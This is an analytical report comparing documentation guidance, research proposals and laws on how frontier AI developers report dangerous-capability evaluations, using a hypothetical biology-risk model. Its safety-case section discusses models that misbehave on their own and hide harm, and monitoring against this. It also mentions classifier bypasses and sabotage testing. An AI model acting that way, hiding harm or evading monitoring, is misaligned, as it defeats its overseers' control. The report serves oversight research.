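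An attacker gains little from this inference. The public tier already includes the model's general level of risk, and a thin report still hides how to misuse the model. Customers and outside researchers lose more, because they get the least evidence about the models that most need checking. If a developer releases a dangerous model behind a classifier, for example, people would have to decide whether to trust the classifier based on the developer's shortest report.

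Using the same headings for every model and noting where something is missing would reduce both problems, but the Forum does not recommend such notes.

Model M fits neither case. Its developer can't claim that the model lacks the relevant capability, but hasn't shown that it crossed a threshold. The Forum offers no advice for a result of "we cannot rule it out", which is probably common, so the developer could justify either a full report or a single line.

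### Model M in the tiers

If the developer chose to be open, it might sort its file like this:

| Part of the file | Tier | What the developer shares |
|---|---|---|
| Research question | Public | Whether Model M could seriously help a novice make a biological weapon |
| Public benchmarks | Public | Full methods and scores |
| Private benchmark | Public in outline | Accuracy, and one question without the virus's name |
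| Missing uplift measurement | Public | Stated as a limitation |
| Enhancements | Public in outline, trusted networks in detail | Hours spent and types of tool; the actual prompts |
| Threat model | Trusted networks, or mostly private | How an attack might unfold, step by step |
| Private test questions | Private | Shared with evaluators who need them |
| Requests that got past the classifier | Private until fixed | Shared with government evaluators |
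| Training data | Private | Possibly a public note on what the developer left out |
| Red team's attack on the classifier | Public in outline | The specialists' backgrounds and the general result |
| Classifier's design and the release argument | No tier | Left to the developer |

Most of this is sensible, and it settles several questions that NIST leaves to the developer, such as what to do with the missed requests after a fix. The main gap is in the last row. The public could learn that Model M's risk was "high" before mitigation and "medium" after it, but not what the mitigation was or why medium was acceptable.

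### Frameworks and capability assessments

Other Forum publications cover much of what the tiers leave out, but they rarely specify who should read the result.

In its November 2024 brief *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the Frontier Model Forum is firmest about limits on risk. A safety framework should define the thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards or becomes unacceptable without them, and explain why the developer chose them. It should also commit the developer to action, such as restricting deployment, if its safeguards are inadequate. A developer following this brief would have written thresholds, which NIST dropped from its January 2025 misuse guidelines.

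The Forum's recommendation on publishing results is much weaker. It says companies should "consider committing" to publish information about their assessments "as appropriate". Its one example is a report confirming that a safeguard has brought a model up to the required standard, a favorable result that a company would publish anyway. The Forum also said that later briefs might cover the publication of model cards. By the end of July 2026, its list of publications had no title on that subject and no revised version of the tiers.

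The report on capability assessments describes three ways to find out whether a model has reached a threshold:

- A relative assessment compares its benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer considers safe.
- A bottleneck assessment tests for a skill that experts think holds most attackers back, such as laboratory technique.
- A threat simulation has novices work through a harmless version of an attack, with and without the model.

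Model M scored too high for a comparison with an older model to be conclusive. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that a bottleneck assessment takes a few days to a couple of weeks, while threat simulations are extremely resource intensive and may not be feasible for every model. So the developer has a reasonable excuse for not measuring uplift before launch, but would have little excuse for never testing the model's advice on laboratory work.

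Reports on bottleneck assessments may explain how the testers chose the pass mark and why the result does or doesn't show that the model removes the bottleneck. Testers also analyse what they might have missed, and may add a margin of error. Some developers write down their questions, scoring rules and planned analysis in advance, which makes it harder to move the pass mark afterwards. The Forum treats this as optional, because testers often find flaws in a design only when they use it. Keeping dated versions of the plan would let testers fix those flaws while leaving a record of what they changed.

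### Safeguards and outside assessors

The closest the Forum comes to covering Model M's release argument is in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025). Some developers, it reports, have begun to document their safeguards as a set of claims, each with its evidence and critical assumptions. The Forum's example is Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 model, which explained the design of the safeguards, why the remaining risk was low enough, and what the company had to keep doing for the safeguards to stay effective. For Model M, the entries might be:

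| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | With the classifier running, a novice can't get complete instructions for a biological weapon |
| Evidence | Specialists attacked the system for several weeks and obtained only fragments |
| Assumption | Real attackers will not do better than the specialists did |
| Operating requirement | The classifier checks every request and answer, and the developer retests it whenever the model changes |

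Writing down the assumption exposes the weakest part of the argument. Over a year, thousands of users will have far more time than a few specialists had, and some will share what they find.

Outside assessors need more documents than the public does. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three kinds of check on a developer's work. To rerun a test, an assessor may need the exact prompts, the scoring rules and a nearly identical version of the model. To judge whether a test measures the right thing, an assessor needs its specifications, the reasons for its design and the statistical methods. A review of the whole safety argument also requires the risk analysis, the thresholds and the criteria for accepting the remaining risk.

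The Forum also advises developers to give assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and to protect intellectual property. This is in tension with its call for comprehensive documentation when assessors review the whole argument, since they can't spot a missing threat model without seeing the list of threat models. The Forum presents this guidance as a description of current practice and notes that no prescribed standards exist.

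### Cyber risk

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) advises developers to state the assumptions behind their threat models, including the tools, skills and resources an attack requires and the kinds of attacker they considered. It also suggests linking each threat to a specific test, so that readers can see which threats have not been tested for.

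The report sets out the six member companies' cyber thresholds side by side. Several depend on words such as "significant" or "material", which the Forum concedes leave room for judgement and make companies harder to compare. The tests vary too. Of nine public benchmarks that the report lists from members' documents, only two appear under more than one company. Developers also give their models different tools and prompts during hacking exercises, which makes the results harder to compare. In biology, the Forum keeps this kind of detail out of the public tier.

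The Forum does not sort cyber results by audience. One reason may be that defenders can use the same information to patch their software, whereas protecting people against a new virus takes much longer.

### Trusted networks in practice

Ten days after publishing the tiers, the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Details of how the agreement worked were still unclear in November 2025, according to *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of a review of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute.

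The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, from May 2026, describes an information-sharing pilot that included all six member companies. They may use the information they receive for nine purposes, all related to safety or security. The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements but gives no examples or figures. It was still exploring how to share information with governments, so this trusted network consisted entirely of competitors. The Forum's *Progress Update* from February had also set a wider aim of developing, for the broader safety community, material that is "too sensitive to release publicly".

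The agreement doesn't quite match the Forum's brief on tiers, which reserves specific vulnerabilities for the private tier, above trusted networks. Vulnerabilities are the first thing members agreed to share. Members are probably right to share them, because a trick that gets past Model M's classifier may well get past a rival's.

The May brief also separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is continuous and, between companies, voluntary. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets set criteria. Incident response means containing the damage. If a researcher found a reliable way past Model M's classifier, the developer would tell the other members. If a customer used that method to obtain instructions for a weapon, the developer might also have to notify the government.

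The Forum warns that broad definitions of an incident would give authorities too many trivial reports to handle, and that companies will share less if sharing triggers a duty to report. Both concerns are reasonable, but the Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary channels, and so far only companies take part in its own channel. Candour is protected differently in aviation, which the Forum cites as a source of lessons. American pilots send confidential reports of near misses to a system run by NASA, a government agency.

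### Companies writing rules for their own disclosure

The Frontier Model Forum's board has six members, one from each member company, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). The companies that would have to publish more under stricter tiers therefore control the body that wrote the tiers.

The argument for letting developers write the disclosure rules is that they know things nobody else does. Only the developer has seen every request that got past its classifier, and only its staff routinely use the model without safeguards. Outsiders might accidentally write rules that require developers to disclose dangerous information.

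This argument is strong for vulnerabilities but weaker for biology. Biologists are the people to judge which facts about a pathogen are dangerous, and most of them don't work for AI companies. A research fund that the Forum now manages paid outside groups to write two of the relevant tests. SecureBio's virology test has 322 questions, which are available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats and had not yet released them, pending a review for information hazards. Outsiders can evidently handle this material and keep it from the public when necessary.

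The companies' interests show most clearly where commercial and safety reasons mix. The Forum keeps training data private because of "misuse risks, proprietary concerns, and attention hazards", so a reader can't tell which reason applies to a given omission. Its handling of enhancements also favours secrecy, because disclosure required a consensus and the support of many experts wasn't enough.

To its credit, the Forum published that disagreement. Its public tier also includes limitations, human baselines and an example question, none of which NIST's base template requires. Judging by these rules, the Forum seems to take the hazards seriously and also to want to protect trade secrets.

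A modest remedy would be for a government evaluator or an independent biosecurity specialist to review what Model M's developer withheld and state publicly whether it was hazardous. The private tier already allows sharing with government agencies, so the only new public disclosure would be a sentence or two.

OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google, which are also Forum members, to create a stronger body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), it would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reports, and certify outside auditors. The companies first wanted government oversight of the body, but the current plan has none. Their model is FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator,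 which is overseen by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The planned body would have the same conflict of interest as the Forum, with more influence. Its auditors could still be useful if they were allowed to read what developers withhold.

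## How the guidance differs from researchers' proposals

Researchers at universities and non-profits have proposed their own ways to document foundation models. These usually cover less than the guidance from NIST, ISO, Partnership on AI (PAI) and the Frontier Model Forum, but are much stricter about what the documentation should contain. STREAM, the most detailed proposal, lets an outsider score a developer's report on a biology benchmark without the developer's help. Like the guidance, the researchers' proposals are voluntary.

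### From model cards to STREAM

Today's system cards descend from model cards, which researchers proposed in 2019. Datasheets for datasets, proposed around the same time, document data in a similar way. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), such documents aim to provide information about training data, intended use, performance limits and known failures. The paper says documentation doesn't reduce risk directly but can help others understand a system well enough to prevent harm.

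In *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) borrowed another format from social media companies, which regularly publish figures on matters such as government requests to remove posts. Google began doing so in 2010, and 88 technology companies had published such reports by 2021. New voluntary reporting then fell steeply. Each company also chose its own statistics, so readers could rarely compare two reports, and a company could leave out anything unflattering.

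Common reporting rules produced more useful figures. When EU law required large platforms to report on their moderators by language, X disclosed more than 2,000 whose primary language was English and at most two each for Polish, Dutch and Hebrew.

Bommasani and colleagues proposed that every foundation model developer regularly report on the same 100 indicators, explain how it calculated its figures and put everything in one place. The indicators come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard on which ten large developers averaged 37 points out of 100 in 2023. NIST's draft template, by contrast, lets each developer decide which optional fields to fill in.

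The indicators show whether a developer has disclosed something, but not whether the disclosure is true. Bommasani and colleagues accept that social media companies rarely gave outsiders enough access to check their figures, and AI developers could limit access in the same way.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, narrowed the subject to benchmarks of chemical and biological ability and went into far more detail. Several of them work at METR and SecureBio, which test frontier models, and Bommasani is also one of the group. They consulted 23 experts, including some at frontier AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria:

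| Group | Criteria | What a developer reports, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | 3 | Which scores would rule a dangerous capability in or out |
| Test design and marking | 9 | Who wrote the answer key, and who checked it |
| Getting the model's best performance | 3 | Prompts, tools, extra training and time limits |
| The model's results | 3 | Average score, margin of error and number of runs |
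| Comparison with people | 5 | How many experts took the test, and how they scored |
| Interpretation | 5 | How long staff had to consider the results, and whether anyone disagreed |

Some criteria are alternatives, so a developer that uses human markers, for instance, doesn't have to describe an automated one. Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and fuller requirements, worth one point. To get half a point for reporting uncertainty, a developer must publish a measure such as a confidence interval, the range in which the true score probably lies. For the full point, it must also state how many times it ran the test.

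McCaslin and colleagues give points only for information in the report itself, so a link to a benchmark's original paper earns none. Developers can withhold hazardous details without losing points if they show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include its statement in the report. The Forum's tiers have no such check.

STREAM measures reporting rather than safety, so a developer could get full marks for perfectly describing a badly designed test. Readers would still have enough information to see that the test was bad.

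### Arguments for safety

A benchmark score doesn't settle whether a model is safe enough to release. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, set standards for judgements such as "Model M has adequate safeguards", as distinct from results such as "Model M scored 64%". To check some of these judgements, outsiders would need the reward model, which scores a model's answers during training, and developers almost never release it. A conference can reject a paper that lacks such evidence, but most system cards are never submitted to one.

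*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an AI system is acceptably safe. It need not be a formal proof, but it should set out the reasoning so that others can challenge it. For Model M, the main claim might be that the model and its classifier together would not seriously help a novice make a biological weapon. Smaller claims about the classifier, the API and the likely attackers would support that claim.

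PAI also recommends a safety case, but only for the decision to develop a frontier model. In its misuse guidelines, NIST recommends recording the basis for a release decision but does not specify the form of the argument.

Delaney and colleagues also propose that each report present the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusions. For Model M, one counterargument would be that nobody has measured uplift, so the developer doesn't know how much harm the classifier has to prevent.

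According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases in other industries can derive specific safety requirements from established regulations and standards, but frontier AI has no such standards yet. Model M's developer could show that its classifier blocks 99% of dangerous test requests, but no standard specifies whether 99% is enough. ISO/IEC 42001 also leaves the developer to set that limit.

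Delaney and colleagues wrote their proposal for models that companies use internally, sometimes long before release. Anthropic's staff, for example, had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. Most of the guidance covers this period in much less detail. PAI, for instance, has far fewer guidelines for closed frontier models than for those available through an API.

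Under the proposal, a developer makes a safety case against two threats: a model that misbehaves on its own, and an employee who misuses or steals a model. For each threat, it presents evidence on three questions:

- **Means:** Could the model or employee cause the harm and hide it?
- **Motive:** Is the model or employee inclined to?
- **Opportunity:** Would access controls and monitoring leave a chance to do it undetected?

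If new evidence undermines the safety case, the developer has 14 days to update it. The update must be comprehensive if the evidence seriously undermines the case, and must cover the factors that changed if it partially does so. The developer also reports every three months, even if nothing has changed. Regulators receive the material on employees in a confidential annex, because that material could help a malicious insider.

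This is one of the fullest recent proposals for a safety report, but it excludes harm from models that are merely incompetent and doesn't cover misuse by customers. Model M's developer would therefore need another document to justify releasing the model publicly.

### The documents side by side

| Document | Subject | Risks | Detail about tests | Public? | Argument for safety? | Can outsiders check compliance? |
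|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's Generative AI Profile | Organisation and its systems | 12 risks of generative AI | Low | Mostly not | Reasons for accepting a risk | No |
| NIST's misuse guidelines | A model and how the developer manages it | Deliberate misuse | High | Developer largely decides | Basis for the release decision | Only with access to the records |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisation | Those the organisation identifies | Low | Mostly not | No, but managers accept the remaining risk | Yes, if they are its auditors |
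| ISO/IEC 42005 | A system's effects | Harm to people and society | Low | Organisation decides | No | No |
| NIST's draft template | Model or dataset | Any | Developer decides | Yes | No | Yes, but one line can conform |
| PAI's guidance | Model, by type and release | Broad | Medium | Test results are | Recommended, for developing frontier models | Partly |
| The Forum's tiers | Single test | Biological | High | In part | No | No |
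| Reports proposed by Bommasani and colleagues | Developer and its models | Broad | 100 fixed indicators | Yes | No | Yes, by scoring |
| STREAM | Single test, plus overall conclusions | Chemical and biological | Very high | Yes, except hazardous details | Brief | Yes, by scoring |
| Safety case | A system in a particular use | Those the argument must rule out | As much as the argument needs | Not necessarily | Yes | Only by judging the argument |
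| Reports proposed by Delaney and colleagues | Internal use of models | Misbehaving AI and insiders | High | Redacted summary | Yes | Mainly regulators |

The documents that contain the least argument are the easiest to check. Two people can usually agree on whether a report states the number of test questions, but they may well disagree on whether a classifier makes a model safe enough. Developers therefore can't replace a safety case with a longer checklist, and they can't expect outsiders to accept a safety case whose tests are poorly documented.

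### Model M's score under six documents

Model M's developer has a worrying result on one biology benchmark. Each document would have it do something different with the result:

| Document | What the developer records | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's misuse guidelines, Practice 4.1 | Tasks, results, sample questions, prompts and settings, and what the result means | Developer decides, but should publish what is safe to publish |
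| NIST's draft template, field 6 | Nothing, unless the score appears elsewhere in the document | Public |
| The Forum's tiers | For a public benchmark, full methods and scores; for a private one, accuracy and an example question | Public, but detailed prompts go to trusted networks |
| PAI's baseline practices | Methods, criteria, results, limitations and gaps | Public |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Test plan, the score in the risk assessment, and who accepted the remaining risk | Staff and auditors |
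| STREAM | All of the details in its six groups that apply | Public, with an outsider's statement on anything hazardous |

A developer could satisfy field 6 and ISO/IEC 42001 without telling the public anything about the test. Under STREAM, its system card might include this entry, with invented figures:

> The test has 300 multiple-choice questions on failed virology experiments. The developer ran all of them ten times on the released version of Model M, without the classifier. The model averaged 64% (95% confidence interval: 59% to 69%). Twelve virologists with internet access averaged 55%. Before the test, the developer told a government evaluator that a score below 50% would rule out serious help to a novice. Two of the eight people on the safety team wanted to measure uplift before release. The chief executive heard their case and decided to release the model with the classifier. The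 evaluator has seen the prompts and confirms that the developer made a serious effort to get the model's best performance.

The uncertainty in a score depends on the number of questions. If the questions are a random sample of those the developer could have asked, the standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is roughly √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. The margin is about 5 percentage points with 300 questions, but it would be nearly 14 points with 48, giving an interval from about 50% to 78%. With 48 questions, the true score could be almost low enough to rule out the danger, or far above the virologists' average.

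The entry also shows that the developer set its limit before it saw the score. No record in NIST's January 2025 misuse guidelines would show this.

### Where the documents conflict

**Prompts and tools.** Under STREAM, a developer publishes a detailed account of how it got the model to perform its best. The Forum's table puts even high-level descriptions of this work in the trusted tier. The developer could largely satisfy both by publishing the hours it spent and the kinds of tools it used, showing the prompts to a government evaluator, and publishing the evaluator's statement.

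PAI's baseline is for developers to publish the results of every pre-release evaluation, while the Forum allows a developer to move its main findings out of the public tier after seeing them. If Model M's score came from a private benchmark and the developer thought the score would attract attackers, the developer could follow either the Forum's guidance or PAI's, but not both.

In the NIST template by Amironesei and Dunietz, a field can contain a reference to information held elsewhere, but such a reference receives no credit under STREAM. A developer can easily avoid this conflict by copying the figures into its system card.

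Amironesei and Dunietz recommend omitting proprietary information and don't require a note in its place. Delaney and colleagues want companies to explain why any missing evidence would be uninformative, because readers otherwise can't distinguish a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment. They cite METR's assessment of GPT-5, in which METR explained that the model's limited abilities made some sabotage tests unnecessary.

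NIST's misuse guidelines mark the summary of possible limitations in a developer's tests and safeguards as internal, whereas under STREAM the developer publicly describes notable uncertainties and disagreements. A developer could keep the full account of these doubts internal and publish a summary.

The researchers also disagree about what to compare a model with. Delaney and colleagues want developers to show that internal use adds little risk beyond that of publicly available AI systems and other tools. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparisons with other models can hide how dangerous a model's abilities are in absolute terms. They generally prefer comparisons with human experts, whose abilities change much more slowly.

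### Three system cards measured against STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) compared the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM. The three cards were published between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed. They were among the most detailed available, so most other developers would probably have done worse.

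Two analysts independently graded the reporting for most benchmarks, but only one did the initial grading for Gemini. All three authors then discussed the grades and settled a few persistent disagreements by majority vote. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections. All three had also helped write STREAM, so they were judging the companies by their own idea of good reporting.

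The study counted 23 criteria, apparently because it treated alternatives as one. For 16 of them, at least one card met the minimum for at least one benchmark, and for eight of those 16, a card earned full marks. No single benchmark came close to this combined total:

| System card | Benchmark | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | An open-ended version of ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 that applied |
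| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude 4 | The best-reported one | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The best-reported ones | 5 of 19 |

Reed and colleagues conclude that the companies could improve quickly by copying one another. For instance, on a virology test that all three used in some form, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while the other two gave human scores but no labelled intervals.

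The researchers' example from the o3 card shows how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which each question has one correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which made the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A reader of the card would have seen no progress, although o3 did better on the harder version. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended method, which came out after the card, but it could have warned that the easier version might not separate strong models.

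Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. This comparison somewhat favors the model, because the experts took the harder version of the virology test.

None of the cards met the remaining seven criteria, which include example questions, full details of prompts and tools, and the evidence that would have changed the developer's conclusion. The lack of example questions is surprising because the Forum, to which all three companies belong, had put a redacted example question in its public tier a month before the o3 card came out. But the Forum's brief lets developers move example tasks to a restricted tier, so the companies may have followed it.

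Developers may worry that a published example would help attackers or end up in training data. Reed and colleagues reply that a developer can remove a pathogen's name, and that publishing one question is much less risky than publishing the whole test. This is convincing, especially for private benchmarks, where readers otherwise have little idea what the model had to do. The Claude 4 card, for example, reported a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons without showing any of them.

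No one appears to have published a repeat of the study with newer models. Reed and colleagues had the impression that system cards were becoming more detailed, so their figures may understate what developers publish now. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a much larger audit of public reporting, but it covers evaluations in general and proposes a permissive format instead of a checklist.

### Why the two sides differ

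When guidance is written by consensus, committee members can block a demanding rule or make it optional, as the Forum's dispute over prompting methods showed. McCaslin and colleagues asked for comments but made the final decisions themselves. They still compromised by changing or dropping criteria that reviewers thought might reveal sensitive information.

NIST's template has to suit every kind of model, so it can't require a comparison with virologists, which would make no sense for a model that forecasts electricity demand. STREAM can be stricter because it covers only one type of test on two types of danger.

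A published limitation or disagreement could become evidence against a developer in court. In one of STREAM's sample answers, three of eight safety staff dispute the company's risk rating. Many company lawyers would want to remove that sentence. The researchers who wrote it don't face the same legal risk, so they may underestimate it.

Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may withhold their prompting methods because these could help attackers or are commercially valuable. STREAM's use of an outside body to review such material addresses both concerns, provided the developer trusts the body and its staff can judge what they are shown.

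The best argument for the official guidance is that it covers much more of what keeps a model safe. STREAM has no criteria on who can stop a release, how the developer protects its weights, or how it responds when someone defeats the classifier. Model M's developer could get full marks for its biology benchmarks and still have no plan for incidents. Broad guidance is also less likely to make a mistake standard practice while the science is new, and McCaslin and colleagues expect to find errors in the first version of STREAM.

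The researchers' best argument is that guidance that lets developers decide what to document gives little protection when a developer has something to hide. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars. The example also shows a limit of their proposal, because a dishonest company could publish a detailed report full of false figures and score well.

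Outside testing protects better against false figures. SecureBio tests models for biological risks before release and has published its own reports separately from the developers, including one on GPT-5.5. It follows the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard and additional principles of its own to keep its assessments independent and transparent. If Model M's developer published a STREAM entry and an outside evaluator reran the benchmark, readers would have a clear claim and could check it against the evaluator's result.

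For frontier developers, the official guidance and the researchers' proposals are mostly complementary. A company could use NIST's misuse guidelines to decide what to record and STREAM to decide what to publish about its biology benchmarks. A bank with a licensed chatbot would have no use for STREAM, and the official guidance would be enough.

### Ideas that entered the guidance

Research has influenced both what NIST covers and what it leaves out. NIST's templates for models and datasets cover much the same ground as model cards and datasheets. NIST chose zero-draft topics that had a "science-backed body of work", which is partly why it left out whole systems. Researchers who want the template to cover safeguards such as Model M's classifier could therefore help by developing and testing a format for them.

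The origin of transparency reports is less clear. Bommasani and colleagues proposed them in February 2024, and NIST recommended them in its misuse guidelines that July. But the researchers had built on earlier calls for such reports from the G7 and the White House.

The Forum's report on mitigations describes safeguards as claims with evidence and assumptions, much like a small safety case. McCaslin and colleagues, in turn, cite the Forum on information hazards and attention hazards.

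Outside criticism may also have influenced NIST's draft. According to CADE, the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that NIST's earlier outline gave governance only a minimal section and labelled it "out of scope". In the July 2026 draft, governance is the only optional model field that the base template recommends filling in. The group also raised the problem of overlap between training data and test questions, which can inflate benchmark scores.

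Government evaluators now give advice that resembles parts of STREAM. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), advises evaluators to state the purpose of a test and the uses it is meant to inform, and to document their metrics, datasets and procedures. The final version of NIST's benchmark guidance, AI 800-2, could include more of STREAM's criteria.

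Researchers could also use NIST's template without waiting for a committee. For example, they could write a profile that made STREAM's criteria mandatory parts of the Evaluation field. The profile could probably also require the details themselves instead of a link. A developer that claimed to conform to it would have to publish the number of questions, the margin of error and the comparison with human experts, or explain why it had no such comparison.

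## Laws and codes that refer to the guidance

Laws and contracts can give developers a reason to follow voluntary guidance. They mainly do this by requiring developers to describe how they use standards, giving those who follow standards a legal defence, presuming that those who follow them comply with the law, or making their use a condition of purchase. American state laws mostly use the weakest of these, the duty to describe, which a developer can satisfy while following very little of the guidance. The EU goes further, but its standards for AI are late, and a code of practice serves in their place for foundation models.

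### Duties to describe the use of standards

SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), covers developers that train a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Model M's developer is assumed to be one of them.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, the first of which is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

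The act defines none of those terms. ISO/IEC 42001 is clearly an international standard. NIST's misuse guidelines come from a national body, but they are a draft and NIST does not call them a standard. The Frontier Model Forum's briefs might count as industry consensus, since all its members are AI companies.

Model M's developer could write either of these entries:

> **Version A.** Our framework draws on relevant national and international standards and on industry best practices.

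> We use the January 2025 draft of NIST AI 800-1 to list threats and record the basis for each release. Our ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers model training and the API. We do not use ISO/IEC 42005 because our customers' uses are too varied for its form.

Version A tells readers almost nothing and may not describe an approach at all. Version B is much more useful but carries more legal risk. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025), a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the developer of Version B released a model without recording its reasons, it would break a promise in its framework and therefore the law. This section can make voluntary guidance binding on a company that promises to follow it, which gives the company's lawyers a good reason to prefer Version A.

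The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a large developer follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Model M's developer could not claim to follow ISO/IEC 42001 while ignoring it, but Version A is too vague to be clearly false.

SB 53 has more effect on system cards. When a large developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and other steps it took under its framework. These summaries can go in a system card. Model M's developer would have to summarise its biology results and probably mention the classifier, neither of which NIST's base template requires. The developer also could not dismiss the biology risk on the grounds that rival chatbots give similar information, because the act excludes only information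 available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model.

The developer may redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger public safety, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the full text for five years. NIST's draft template has no such rule for withheld test results. The act only encourages developers, though, to match industry best practices in the quality of their reports.

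The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's list almost word for word but is slightly stricter, because the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject. Version A would be hard to defend under that wording. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The governor signed the amended text on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

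New York law could also make a voluntary federal document binding on a developer that chooses to follow it. Developers must normally report a critical safety incident to a new state office within 72 hours. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, and a developer can then declare that it will follow that document instead. If the developer fails to meet the document's standards, it violates New York law. The incident practices that NIST and two other agencies published in October 2026 would qualify only if their reporting standards were at least as strict as New York's.

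The main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has a similar clause, but it omits the word "standards" and refers to "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". The bill would also give an Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, including for this clause, so that official could decide that Version A was not enough. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July 2026. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

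### Defences for developers that follow the guidance

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* names NIST's Generative AI Profile. The act has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. It offers a limited defence, under which a company escapes liability if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways. An internal review is one of them, but it counts only if the company "substantially complies" with the latest version of the profile or another recognised risk management framework.

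A company that finds a violation through red teaming or a customer complaint has a defence even if it does not follow the profile. A developer that tests its models thoroughly therefore gains little from the clause.

It matters even less for Model M's biology risk. Most of the act's prohibitions cover intentional conduct, such as deploying a system in order to encourage people to commit crimes. A developer is also not liable just because someone else used its system in a prohibited way, so Model M's developer would probably not be liable under the act if an attacker got weapons advice from the model.

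The defence could help a developer whose internal review finds that a product team tuned Model M to push users towards illegal betting. The attorney general must give the developer 60 days to fix the violation before suing. Even if the developer has stopped the practice, the attorney general could then sue over what happened. A court could impose a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation it considers uncurable. To use the defence, the developer would have to prove substantial compliance with the profile, and its best evidence would be a dated table of its records for each action in the profile.

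The Texas act refers to the "most recent version" of the NIST profile, so any revision by NIST would change what companies must do to qualify for the defence, without a vote in Texas. If NIST removed the section on information integrity, for example, companies could stop doing that work and still use the defence.

Colorado's 2024 AI act gave this kind of guidance legal weight, but the guidance lost it when the state replaced the act before it took effect. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that the original act required companies using AI for important decisions about consumers to take reasonable care, which they could demonstrate with a risk programme consistent with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. LawFuel also mentions ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for such programmes. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026.

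Colorado's new law drops the duty of care, the risk programme and the affirmative defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Companies have less need for the defence now that there is no duty of care, but a company that had built a programme around NIST's framework to comply in Colorado lost the programme's legal benefit before using it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it. The law keeps documentation duties for automated tools that materially influence decisions about consumers, which could include a customer's use of Model M to screen tenants.

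### Harmonised standards in the EU

A harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that a product meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Article 40 of the EU AI Act applies this rule to high-risk AI systems, such as tools that screen job applicants, and to general-purpose AI models, the EU's term for foundation models. A regulator can still challenge the product but has to overcome the presumption.

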